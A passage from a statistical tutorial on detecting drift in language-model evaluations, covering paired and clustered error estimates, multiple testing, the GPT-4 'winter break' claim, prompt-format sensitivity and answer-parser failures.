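For a fixed number of requests, new questions are never worse than repeats, because new questions reduce every error term and repeats reduce only the one from randomness in the replies. Repeats make sense when good questions are scarce and the replies are noisy, but they don't help if the model always answers the same way. They do almost as well as new questions if ω² is small. It often should be small in drift studies, since the two waves compare versions of one model. In Wang's closest parallel, two models trained from the same starting point were tested on SWE-bench Verified, and the error due to the choice of questions was only about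 a sixth of the error due to random replies. Averaging 36 replies per question would have cut the total error to about a quarter.

With a closed model, the evaluator can't collect more March replies in June. If March has one reply per question, the minimum detectable change in the example is 3.0 points even with unlimited June replies. It is therefore worth collecting many replies in the first wave, before there is any reason to suspect a change.

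Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from a model's answers. In his example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Most of that variance cancels in a paired comparison, so his argument is weaker for drift. But a temperature of 0 can still misrepresent the size of a change. If the model's chance of being right falls from 90% to 60%, it still gets the question right every time, while a fall from 51% to 49% takes it from always right to always wrong.

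Wang also objects to error bars that come only from rerunning the same questions, because they leave out the variation from choosing those questions. Whether this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the evaluator in the example collects 16 replies per question and finds a fall of 1 point. The standard error is 0.3 points when it includes only the randomness in the replies, so the system's answers to these 500 questions have almost certainly changed. It rises to 0.7 points when it also includes the choice of questions, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model got worse at questions of this kind. The smaller error is enough for a claim of drift, which concerns only the same inputs. Most published claims are broader, such as that a model has become worse at mathematics or coding, and they require the larger error.

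### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption, for example by including several questions about one passage or the same problem in several languages. If the model starts misreading a passage, it can get every question about it wrong at once, and treating those questions as independent makes the error bars too short.

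The remedy is to let each group, or cluster, count as a unit. Take each question's difference d, subtract the average difference d̄, add up the results within each cluster, and square the sums:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_clusters ( Σ_questions (d − d̄) )² )

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so it is larger than the unclustered one when scores on the questions in a cluster change together. The two are about the same if the scores change independently, because the deviations mostly cancel.

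Suppose the 500 questions are really 100 problems in five wordings each, and the score changes for wordings of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. With m questions per cluster and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 3 here. The paired standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.4 points and z decreases from 2.85 to 1.65, so the drop in score is no longer significant.

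Miller measured the effect of clustering on the scores of Anthropic models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 math problems into several languages, and only 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. These ratios apply to single scores. They may be smaller for a paired difference, because the difficulty a passage has in both waves cancels out, so the evaluator should calculate them from the differences.

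Repeated replies to the same question also form a cluster. Sixteen replies to each of 500 questions are not 8,000 independent observations, so the analysis should first average the replies to each question.

### Errors that more data doesn't reduce

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that ordinary standard errors leave out the variance that comes from the evaluator's choices, such as the judge and the wording of the prompt. A different judge or wording would have given a different score, and adding questions doesn't shrink that difference. Messing estimates the variance from each choice using a pilot that tries the choices in combination.

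In his tests on safety ratings and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Kaplan cites a gap of 40 to 60%. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety test, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreement between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, which needs no judge, about 80% of the variance came from the questions.

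More data can make a naive confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing compared chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies, using one judge and one prompt at a time. With 100 comparisons, the 95% interval contained the average over all three judges and five prompts reasonably often. With 2,000, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from one judge and prompt.

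How far this correction applies to drift is debatable. If both waves use the same judge and prompt, a constant bias cancels out, but the judge's unusually strong reaction to the kind of change that occurred does not. The same issue arises in Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's intervals, which cover only reruns of the same 89 tasks, don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Once Messing accounts for the choice of harness, the intervals overlap for all 16. This is a good reason not to call one model better than its neighbor in general, but it doesn't refute a finding that one model's score under a fixed harness fell between March and June.

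A test setup can also vary from day to day without anyone changing it, because many models receive the current date in a hidden part of the prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) ran six open models on four benchmarks and changed only that date. Reruns with the same date matched exactly. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the questions switched between right and wrong, but the scores moved by a median of only 2.3 points. Flips in random directions would move the score on a set of 96 questions by about 2.1 points on average, so the date behaves much like a coin toss for each affected question. Moving the date by one day flipped 4.3% of the questions.

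On 500 questions, 6.6% is 33 flips, which gives a standard error of about 1.1 points even for a model that is otherwise perfectly repeatable. A null test completed in one afternoon would miss all of this variation. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a closed model, a pinned version of GPT-5.1 tested twice a day for a week in December 2025 with a temperature of 0 and reasoning off. The two runs on any one day always had identical scores, but scores varied between days by up to 4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The paper attributes this to the date, although a change on OpenAI's servers between days would look the same from outside.

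### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The unpaired comparison in the example showed no significant difference, but the result was compatible with a fall of 9 points. To support a claim of stability, the evaluator has to show that any change is too small to matter.

This begins with deciding, before the data come in, how large a change would matter. Suppose the evaluator settles on 3 points, repeats the test in September and compares it with June. The model loses 22 questions and gains 20, a fall of 0.4 points with a standard error of 1.3. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One asks whether the data rule out a fall of 3 points or more, and the other whether they rule out a rise that large. Both succeed if the 90% interval lies inside the range from −3 to +3. The interval is

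−0.4 ± 1.645 × 1.3

or from −2.5 to +1.7, so the September result supports the claim that accuracy changed by less than 3 points. The equivalence bound is 2.5 points, the largest change the data still allow. If the evaluator had chosen a margin of 2 points, the result would have been inconclusive: no sign of a change, and no proof of stability either.

Showing that a model is stable takes more data than people tend to expect. Even if nothing had changed, this design had only about a 50% chance of passing the 3-point test. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 800 questions.

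The average can also stay the same when individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If 100 questions had flipped in the September comparison, 50 in each direction, the average would not have moved, but the system would almost certainly have been different. Evaluators should therefore compare the number of flips, as well as the average, with the null test. The September comparison had 42 flips, close to the 40 in the null test, so there is little sign of canceling changes.

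### Testing every week

So far the evaluator has compared two waves. Someone who tests an unchanged model every week at the 5% level has a 95% chance of avoiding a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

and the average number is 2.6.

Weekly tests usually aren't independent, because each one compares the new wave with the same first wave. With waves of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm is then about 63%. That is lower than it would be for independent tests, but the false alarms bunch together. If the first wave happened to score unusually high, later waves will seem to show a decline week after week, and the repetition will look like confirmation.

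The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 52 tests, each has to be significant at about the 0.1% level, which requires a difference of 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. The minimum detectable change for the paired design rises from 3.9 to 5.8 points. The fall from 80% to 76% would no longer count as significant if the June test was one of 52 weekly tests. This makes published claims hard to judge, because someone who tests every week can report only the worst result and present it as a simple comparison of two dates.

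Confirming an alarm with new data takes fewer resources. If the evaluator reports drift only when a second, independent test is also significant, the chance of a false report falls to 0.25% per week, or about 12% over a year. The second test needs new replies for both waves being compared, because reusing an unlucky first wave would reproduce the alarm.

### Testing many things at once

The same problem arises when one wave yields many scores. With ten independent metrics, an unchanged model has a 40% chance of showing at least one significant change. Suppose the ten p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large if nothing had changed) are 0.002, 0.0055, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.04, and the other five are above 0.2. Three standard corrections give different answers:

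| Method | Rule | What it limits to 5% | Changes declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each p-value below 0.05 | False alarms per metric | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Each p-value below 0.05/10 | Chance of any false alarm | 1 |
| Holm | Smallest below 0.05/10, next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure | Chance of any false alarm | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/10, and declare the k smallest | Expected share of false alarms among the changes declared | 4 |

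Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer changes, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni's except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a few false positives are acceptable because the evaluator will test each result again. An evaluator who plans to accuse a provider of degrading a model should use Holm's method.

Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates that most disturbed each model, then tested 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On a 96-question test of following instructions, Llama-3.2-3B with one such date failed 23 questions it had otherwise passed and passed 5 it had otherwise failed. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.0009. The result remains significant under a strict correction for repeated testing, which multiplies the p-value by 24 to give 0.022.

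Arawjo points out that Bonferroni's correction is too strict when the comparisons share questions, as metrics from the same wave do, because false alarms in correlated metrics tend to occur together. A permutation test can account for this correlation. The evaluator flips a coin for each question and, on heads, swaps its March and June replies along with all their scores, then recalculates every metric and records the largest z. This is repeated several thousand times. If the system hasn't changed, the March and June replies are interchangeable, so the recorded values show how large the largest z gets by chance. A metric's original z is significant only if it exceeds 95% of them. Related questions should be swapped together.

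### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Bonferroni's method requires evaluators to fix the number of tests in advance, but some want to check the results whenever they like and stop once the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, doing this indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm. Tests that remain valid at any stopping time avoid this problem by treating the evidence as winnings in a game that is fair if the model hasn't changed.

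The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the model has got worse. Each lost question, which the model used to get right and now gets wrong, multiplies the money by 4/3. Each gained question, where the reverse happens, multiplies it by 2/3. If losses and gains are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet that starts with one unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, however long it runs. An evaluator who reports a decline only on reaching 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

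In the example, 35 losses and 15 gains would turn one unit into

(4/3)³⁵ × (2/3)¹⁵ ≈ 54

which is enough. To cover improvements as well, the evaluator puts half the money on each direction and ends with about 27 units. The equivalent p-value is 1/27, or 0.037, against 0.007 for the exact test on the same questions. That is the price of being free to stop at any point.

The evaluator has to fix the multipliers before seeing the replies, and may use each baseline reply only once. Reusing replies would let chance variation in the first wave affect every weekly bet, and the game would no longer be fair. For a year of weekly tests, the evaluator therefore has to collect enough baseline replies at the start. Control charts, which track a score over time, are an alternative for routine monitoring.

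### Did GPT-4 Turbo take a winter break?

In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or telling them to finish the work themselves. On December 8, OpenAI's ChatGPT account replied that the company had not updated the model since November 11 and was looking into the problem (Science Times, 2023). Some users proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December, and that it did the same when the system prompt included a December date.

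Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this on December 11. He gave GPT-4 Turbo one programming task through the API with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other saying it was December, and collected 477 replies for each. According to his post, which Willison reproduced, the replies averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

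Others could not reproduce the result. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt with 80 replies per month, which gave a p-value of about 0.089. Ian Arawjo, then at Harvard, posted on December 12 that he couldn't reproduce the effect "at N=240". He added that a t-test was invalid because reply lengths weren't normally distributed. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo also ran a test suited to such data and found no difference.

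The attempt with 80 replies is very weak evidence. Lynch's figures imply that the length of individual replies had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 replies per month, the standard error of the difference would be about 100 characters and the minimum detectable change about 280, more than the 212 that Lynch found. If his effect was real and exactly that size, this replication had only about a 57% chance of finding it. Arawjo's result is stronger evidence, though his post doesn't make clear whether he used 240 replies per month or in total. His chance of finding the effect was about 96% if he used 240 per month and 74% if he used 240 in total.

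Arawjo's objection to the t-test is less convincing. The test requires the averages, not the individual replies, to be roughly normal, and averages of 477 replies usually are, even if the replies are skewed. Miller relies on the same principle for scores on large tests. Picking the two most different months can't explain Lynch's result either, because his p-value stays below 0.00002 even when multiplied by 66, the number of possible pairs of months.

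Lynch's test is weak mainly because it used only one task. He had 477 repeats, but n in the variance formula was 1. The repeats precisely measured the difference on that task but not how it varies between tasks, so they could not show that GPT-4 Turbo generally writes less in December. He also compared only two versions of the prompt. Almost any change to a prompt can shift reply length slightly, and with enough repeats even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. A real difference between these two prompts might therefore have nothing to do with the season.

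Later studies of hidden dates make a seasonal explanation less likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine open models with every date in 2024. On multiple-choice questions, the median correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02, and a date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. However, they measured accuracy rather than response length, and a correlation over the whole year could miss a dip in December. Individual models can also be sensitive to particular months. Zahran and colleagues found that January dates changed the output of Llama-3.2-3B five times as much as the median date did.

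A better test of the winter-break idea would use many tasks and all twelve months, with several dates in each. The evaluator would compare each task's average reply length in December with its average in the other months, and treat each task as one observation. If December replies were shorter on 20 of 25 tasks, the p-value would be 0.004, and the result would apply to more than one prompt. Lynch's 954 replies reportedly cost about $28, which could instead have paid for about three replies to each of 25 tasks in each month.

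## Prompt format and answer extraction

Lynch tested the winter-break idea on a single task. Most drift studies are similarly limited because they use one prompt format for every question, so their results may hold only for that format. The format also affects how the model lays out its reply. If the layout changes, the parser may fail to find the answer, and measured accuracy can change even when the model's answers are just as accurate as before.

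### Drift on one wording and not another

Let S_tf be the score in wave t with prompt format f. It can be written as

S_tf = μ + T_t + P_f + I_tf + e_tf

where μ is the overall average, T_t is the effect of time on all formats alike, and P_f is the effect of the format in all waves alike. I_tf is the interaction, meaning how much better or worse this format does in this wave than the other terms predict, and e_tf is chance. The change between two waves with the same format is

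S₂f − S₁f = (T₂ − T₁) + (I₂f − I₁f) + (e₂f − e₁f)

The format effect P_f cancels when both waves use the same prompt. A clumsy prompt that lowers the model's score by 10 points in both waves creates no apparent drift. If the evaluator rewords the prompt between waves, the difference between the two format effects becomes part of the measured drift.

Keeping the prompt identical does not remove the interaction between model version and prompt format. A change measured with one wording reflects a real change in how the system handles that wording, but another wording may show no change or the opposite change. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's score on counting happy numbers fell by 48.4 points when the prompt asked it to think step by step and rose by 5.0 points when the prompt did not. The average change was a fall of 21.7 points, and the interaction made each format's change differ from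 that average by 26.7 points.

Huang's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August shows a smaller interaction. The effect of option order roughly halved between the two months, so an evaluator who used only one order would have measured a different amount of drift from one who used only the other.

### How much the format matters

The standard early reference is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They varied features that don't change a prompt's meaning, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they found differences of up to 76 points for one Llama 2 model. For GPT-3.5, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points over 53 tasks, and the gap reached 56 points on one task. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and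 instruction tuning did not remove the effect.

Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format's performance correlates only weakly between models. If a provider puts a different model behind an alias, the evaluator should therefore expect a sizable interaction between model and format.

A small test on newer models illustrates how the choice of prompt format could determine whether a model appears to improve or get worse. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked models to calculate how electricity flows through a grid, using four prompt formats and 50 cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error ranged from 0.257 to 0.789 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.545 to 0.772, and the format that gave Gemini its smallest error gave Claude its largest. If Claude and then Gemini had been successive versions under one name, the error would have fallen by two thirds with that format but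 risen with the format that gave Gemini its largest error.

Current models can still fail badly on a particular format. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36.4% and 66.9% on five legal classification tasks with a standard prompt that included worked examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored above 87% on all five. GPT-5.4 got 143 of 154 questions right (92.9%) on one of these tasks when given a simpler prompt without examples. An evaluator who saw only the lower score could easily have mistaken it for a lost capability.

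The position of the instruction in the prompt can also affect scores. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on labelling the sentiment of a sentence or the topic of a news item. When they moved the instruction away from the text, accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and test, by 6 to 47 points. The same move made little difference on two tests of reasoning. They suggest that a lone sentence without an adjacent instruction looks like text to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this explanation. Papers rarely report where the instruction was, so two groups can run the same test on the same model and get very different scores.

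Other measured effects are much smaller. Messing found that average MMLU accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. *Brittlebench* (2026), which altered the prompts of existing tests without changing their meaning, found that the variation persists across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, and that it can change which model ranks higher. The effect varies so much by model and task that evaluators have to measure it on their own tests.

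A measured bias can depend on wording, just as a score can. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna tended to give the affirmative verdict on moral dilemmas, even after Huang had balanced the order of the options, their letters and the direction of the question. On a scale from −1 to +1, this tendency was +0.42 when the opposite question differed by only one word, "oppose" instead of "approve". When Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it instead, the tendency dropped to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Two other pairs of labels gave similar drops, from +0.39 to +0.13 and from +0.38 to +0.07. The full rewrite also revealed a pull toward the word "no", which measured −0.29, compared with −0.03 under the one-word change.

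Huang collected responses to the two wordings three to fourteen days apart, so some of the difference could be drift. For one dilemma whose wording did not change, a bias measure moved by 0.17 in that time. If each of the 18 dilemmas had independent noise of that size, their average would vary by only about 0.04, so the rewording probably explains most of the 0.29 drop. An evaluator who had used the first wording in June and the second in August would have reported that the bias had almost disappeared.

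### Sensitive models or rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six tests with 12 prompt templates each. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When a judge model decided whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. Twelve scores that far apart must have a standard deviation of about 3.5 or more, so the range is probably 1.7.)

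With a judge, the rankings of four open models also became more consistent. The average correlation between the rankings from two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, where changing the template still often changed which model ranked higher.

This is good evidence against one kind of scoring, but it is limited for closed models. On the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers instead of scoring a written reply, and Hua and colleagues could do this only for the open models. For the closed models, those tests show that judged scores are stable, but not that another method would have made them unstable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a carefully built rule-based parser gave scores about as stable as the judge's, so an evaluator may need only a better parser.

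The paper's human annotators read the replies to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template, and on GPQA only 52% did. Rigid parsing can't explain this, because people judged the replies. Changing the wording alters many individual answers, though the changes largely cancel out in the average. They would still add noise to a paired comparison if the template differed between waves.

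A judge may also be sensitive to the wording of its own prompt, so replacing a parser with a judge could just move the problem to another part of the harness. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents a benchmark for this sensitivity.

The clearest example of a scoring artifact is an error Karmakar and Chatterjee found in their own harness, which marked a reply correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. When they asked five models to reason before answering questions from ARC-Challenge, average accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 79.6% for the other formats and the 25% expected from guessing. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is B", accuracy rose to 75.5%, so the scoring rule had caused about 94% of the drop.

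Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, reaches a similar conclusion from 140,000 replies by four open models. Each question came in five "wrappers", which specified different layouts for the answer. The average gap between the best and worst wrapper was 76.3 points for Phi-4 and 2.4 points for the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B. One wrapper required a JSON object with no other markup. Phi-4 opened 85.3% of these replies with a code fence, the parser could read only 2.8% of them, and accuracy was 0.7%. Across all combinations of model, test and wrapper, accuracy correlated with the share of readable replies at 0.825. Part of that correlation is built in, because the harness counted every unreadable reply as wrong, so accuracy could not exceed the readable share.

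### Several formats in every wave

An evaluator can guard against the interaction by asking the questions in several formats and using the same formats in every wave. The evaluator first lists the choices that should not matter, such as the wording of the instruction, its position, the separators and the option labels, then draws about ten combinations at random and fixes their exact text. If an older series exists in one format, adding that format to the set preserves the comparison with earlier waves.

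Messing requires all variants to measure the same thing, with the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring held constant. Adding "think step by step" changes the amount of reasoning, so the evaluator should run it as a separate condition and report its results separately.

Drawing formats at random matters because evaluators are tempted to choose the one that works best. Suppose someone tries 20 formats in March and keeps the one with the highest score. Part of that score is luck that won't recur in June, and part may come from a good fit with the March version of the model. Both make the model look worse in June, even if its average over all formats has not changed.

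Asking 500 questions in ten formats takes 5,000 requests per wave. An evaluator can reduce this to 500 by randomly assigning each question one of the ten formats and keeping that assignment in every wave, so that each question can still be compared with itself. The estimated change for any single format is then imprecise because it depends on 50 questions, but the average across all questions doesn't depend on one wording.

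Suppose an evaluator can afford the full design, and the ten formats show changes between March and June of

−9, −7, −6, −5, −4, −4, −2, −1, 0 and +2 points

The score fell by an average of 3.6 points across the ten formats. The standard deviation of the ten changes is 3.4, so the standard error of the average is 3.4 / √10, or about 1.1. The multiplier for 95% confidence with ten formats is 2.26, so the interval runs from −6.0 to −1.2. The model has got worse on these questions over formats of this kind, though testing only the first format would have shown a fall of 9 points and testing only the last a rise of 2.

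Some of the spread between formats is chance. In the null test used earlier, 40 of 500 answers flipped, which gives each format's change a standard deviation of about 1.3 points if the system stays the same. Subtracting the squares leaves

√(3.4² − 1.3²) ≈ 3.1 points

for the interaction. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one reply per prompt tend to skip this step and attribute sampling noise to the prompts. The noise can be considerable. In Mehta's data, 42.3% of the question and wrapper combinations produced more than one answer over five identical requests.

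With a single format, an interaction of 3.1 points would have added uncertainty that the evaluator could not see. More questions would not have reduced it, because it shrinks only as formats are added. Repeat runs do not reveal a format effect either. In simulated data from the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), five repeats of each prompt agreed almost perfectly, but the average rating ranged from 2.47 to 3.04 across prompts.

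The same tutorial shows that three or four prompts are too few to measure the spread. Its 95% interval for the variance between prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996. If format effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate with four formats, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave results close to those from more than 100 on ARC-Challenge, so ten or twelve is a reasonable number. The evaluator should publish the change on each format along with the average change, so readers can see whether one or two formats produced most of the average.

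### How a parser loses answers

Using several prompt formats doesn't help if the parser misses answers in all of them. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a rule-based parser found no answer in 6.0% of 14,400 replies from Gemma 4 31B and 4.7% of 14,400 replies from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A steady 5% failure rate does little harm to a comparison between waves, but a model update that changes the rate could distort the comparison.

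Markup is the most common reason parsers fail to read answers. In 2023 it made GPT-4's coding performance appear to collapse when it had improved, and it still causes parsing failures with newer models. Huang had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer some questions with "+" or "−". A strict parser read 12.0% of the replies and a more tolerant one read 97.5%, because Haiku had put formatting characters around the signs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the strict parser missed 2,400 replies on one set of questions. All but one became readable when Huang allowed a full stop inside the bold markers around the answer. Ignoring capitalization recovered another 1,809 answers, nearly all French or German words for yes and no.

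An overall failure rate can hide such problems. Across more than 250,000 of Huang's replies with answer labels, the strict parser extracted answers from 97.4% and the tolerant one from 98.0%, even though the strict parser failed on almost all of Haiku's replies in one format.

Lost replies are also rarely a random sample. For Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning, the share that the strict parser could read ranged from 44% to 78%, depending on how the question was phrased and which option came first. The share was 54% on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and 75% on the others. These uneven losses changed a conclusion about the model's yes-no bias. With the strict parser, the bias at maximum reasoning did not differ clearly from the bias with reasoning off, but with a more tolerant combination of parsers, reasoning clearly reduced it.

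Numbers create similar problems in other languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely available parser for math problems in several languages. The parser returns an empty answer if the reply lacks a fixed phrase. It also treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros that follow. In German, "2.000" means two thousand, but this parser would read it as 2. If an update made a model follow German conventions more closely, its German math score would fall.

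A reply can also end before the model gives its answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee limited written reasoning to 256 tokens, and Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes repeated itself until it reached the limit. It scored 71.0% when they searched its replies for an answer, and 89.6% when they instead added "answer:" to the end of each reply and forced the model to choose a letter. An evaluator can't use the second method to rescore an old wave of a closed model, because the old model would have to generate new output.

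Reasoning models are especially prone to this. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had a 92-point gap between its best and worst prompts on the sentiment test, by far the largest of ten models. Karmakar and Chatterjee list it as an outlier. A likely reason is that replies on this test were limited to 32 tokens, too few for a model that starts to reason before it answers. On APIs that count hidden reasoning toward the output limit, a model that reasons for longer than before may reach the limit and return an empty reply. The harness would then record a wrong answer, though the model might have solved the problem with a higher limit.

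Refusals need their own category. A refusal contains no answer to parse, so counting it as an error makes a change in refusal policy look like a loss of accuracy. Huang recorded refusals separately and, among the replies with answer labels, found more than twice as many refusals as unreadable replies.

The hardest failures to notice are those in which the parser finds an answer and the harness wrongly rejects it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 open models to end with "Final answer:" and compared rule-based scoring with the verdicts of a judge model that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. They split the error in each score into two parts:

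| Model and type of test | Error in the score | From replies the parser couldn't read | From answers the harness wrongly rejected or accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, math | −30.4 points | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, finding answers in a text | −28.7 points | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 points | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 points | −0.1 | +0.2 |

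Many of the rejected answers followed the format but contained more words than the scoring rule allowed. An evaluator who tracked only the rate of parsing failures would have missed the errors in Gemma's score for finding answers in a text and in Qwen's multiple-choice score. The errors also differ greatly between models of similar size. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports that rule-based scoring put Gemma 3 27B ahead of Qwen 3 32B on MMLU, while human readers and a judge model put Qwen ahead.

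Better extraction doesn't always change the result. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared model rankings in Korean and English, then rescored the Korean replies with an improved parser. The rankings in each category hardly changed.

### Best and worst cases

Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly in both March and June. In March the parser can't read 2% of the replies, and in June, after a change of layout, it can't read 12%. The harness counts unreadable replies as wrong. If these replies are right as often as the others, the scores are

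March: 0.98 × 80% = 78.4%

June: 0.88 × 80% = 70.4%

The model appears to have lost 8 points. Significance tests don't detect this error, because the score really did fall and only the interpretation is wrong. Even the unpaired test gives z = 2.9.

The evaluator doesn't know the true accuracy, but can calculate how far off the score could be. In the worst case, every unreadable reply is wrong, and in the best case, every one is right:

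| Wave | Marked right | Unreadable | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 78.4% | 2% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| June | 70.4% | 12% | 70.4% | 82.4% |

If s₁ and s₂ are the scores and u₁ and u₂ the unreadable shares, the true change lies between

s₂ − s₁ − u₁ and s₂ − s₁ + u₂

which is between −10 and +4 points here. These data can't even establish whether accuracy rose or fell. The bounds include only the uncertainty from unreadable replies, so the evaluator still has to add the usual margin for chance at both ends.

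Leaving out the unreadable replies gives the right answer in this example, since 70.4 / 88 and 78.4 / 98 both equal 80%. This works only because the example assumes that the unreadable replies are correct as often as the readable ones. Mehta's results for Phi-4 show that this assumption can be badly wrong. About 25% of the few JSON replies that the parser could read were correct (0.7 / 2.8), while the model averaged at least 76% with its best wrapper.

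Leaving unreadable replies out of the accuracy score can also produce a false improvement. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes them because they showed contradictory answers, extreme length and endless repetition, which it treats as faults of the models. If a model gets 400 of 500 questions right in March, and in June repeats itself endlessly on 60 of the questions it used to get wrong, its score rises from 80% to 91% (400 of 440) without one new correct answer.

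Reading the replies is the best way to narrow the bounds. In the example there are 10 unreadable replies in March and 60 in June, so one person can read them all in an afternoon. If March's true accuracy was 80%, June's was more than 3 points lower only if fewer than 55% of its unreadable replies were right. For a test with 10,000 questions, the evaluator can read a random 50 of the 1,200 unreadable replies. If about 80% of them are right, the standard error that this sample adds to the June score is

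12 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.7 points

which is small next to the original range of 12 points.

### One parser for every wave

All of these repairs depend on the archive of raw replies. The archive should also include the reason the API gives for ending each reply, which helps distinguish truncated replies and refusals from finished ones. Whenever the parser changes, the new version should rescore every wave.

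A parser developed on March's replies will fail more often on June's, even if the evaluator uses the same version for both. The evaluator should therefore develop the parser on a mixture of replies from both waves, without seeing the dates or scores, and freeze it before calculating the result. Otherwise, they could keep adjusting the rules until the difference disappears or becomes significant.

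Running a strict and a tolerant parser on the same responses shows how much the choice of parser affects the results. In the debate study, 55 (5.75%) of the 957 cases that both parsers could classify changed category depending on the parser. If the evidence for drift depends on which parser the evaluator uses, the report should give both results.

The evaluator should also check a sample of the readable replies by hand, because the bounds assume that the parser reads them correctly. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a hand check of 500 replies, in which the parser extracted a wrong answer 0.9% of the time. If a person checks 100 random replies from a wave and finds no mistakes, the true misreading rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 replies with no mistakes. The evaluator should shuffle the waves together and hide the dates so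 that the checker can't favor one wave.

Mehta recommends the structured-output modes that some providers offer, which force replies into a fixed layout. These modes prevent most parsing failures, but they add another component that the provider can change without notice, and they hide any drift in how the model formats its replies when no format is enforced.

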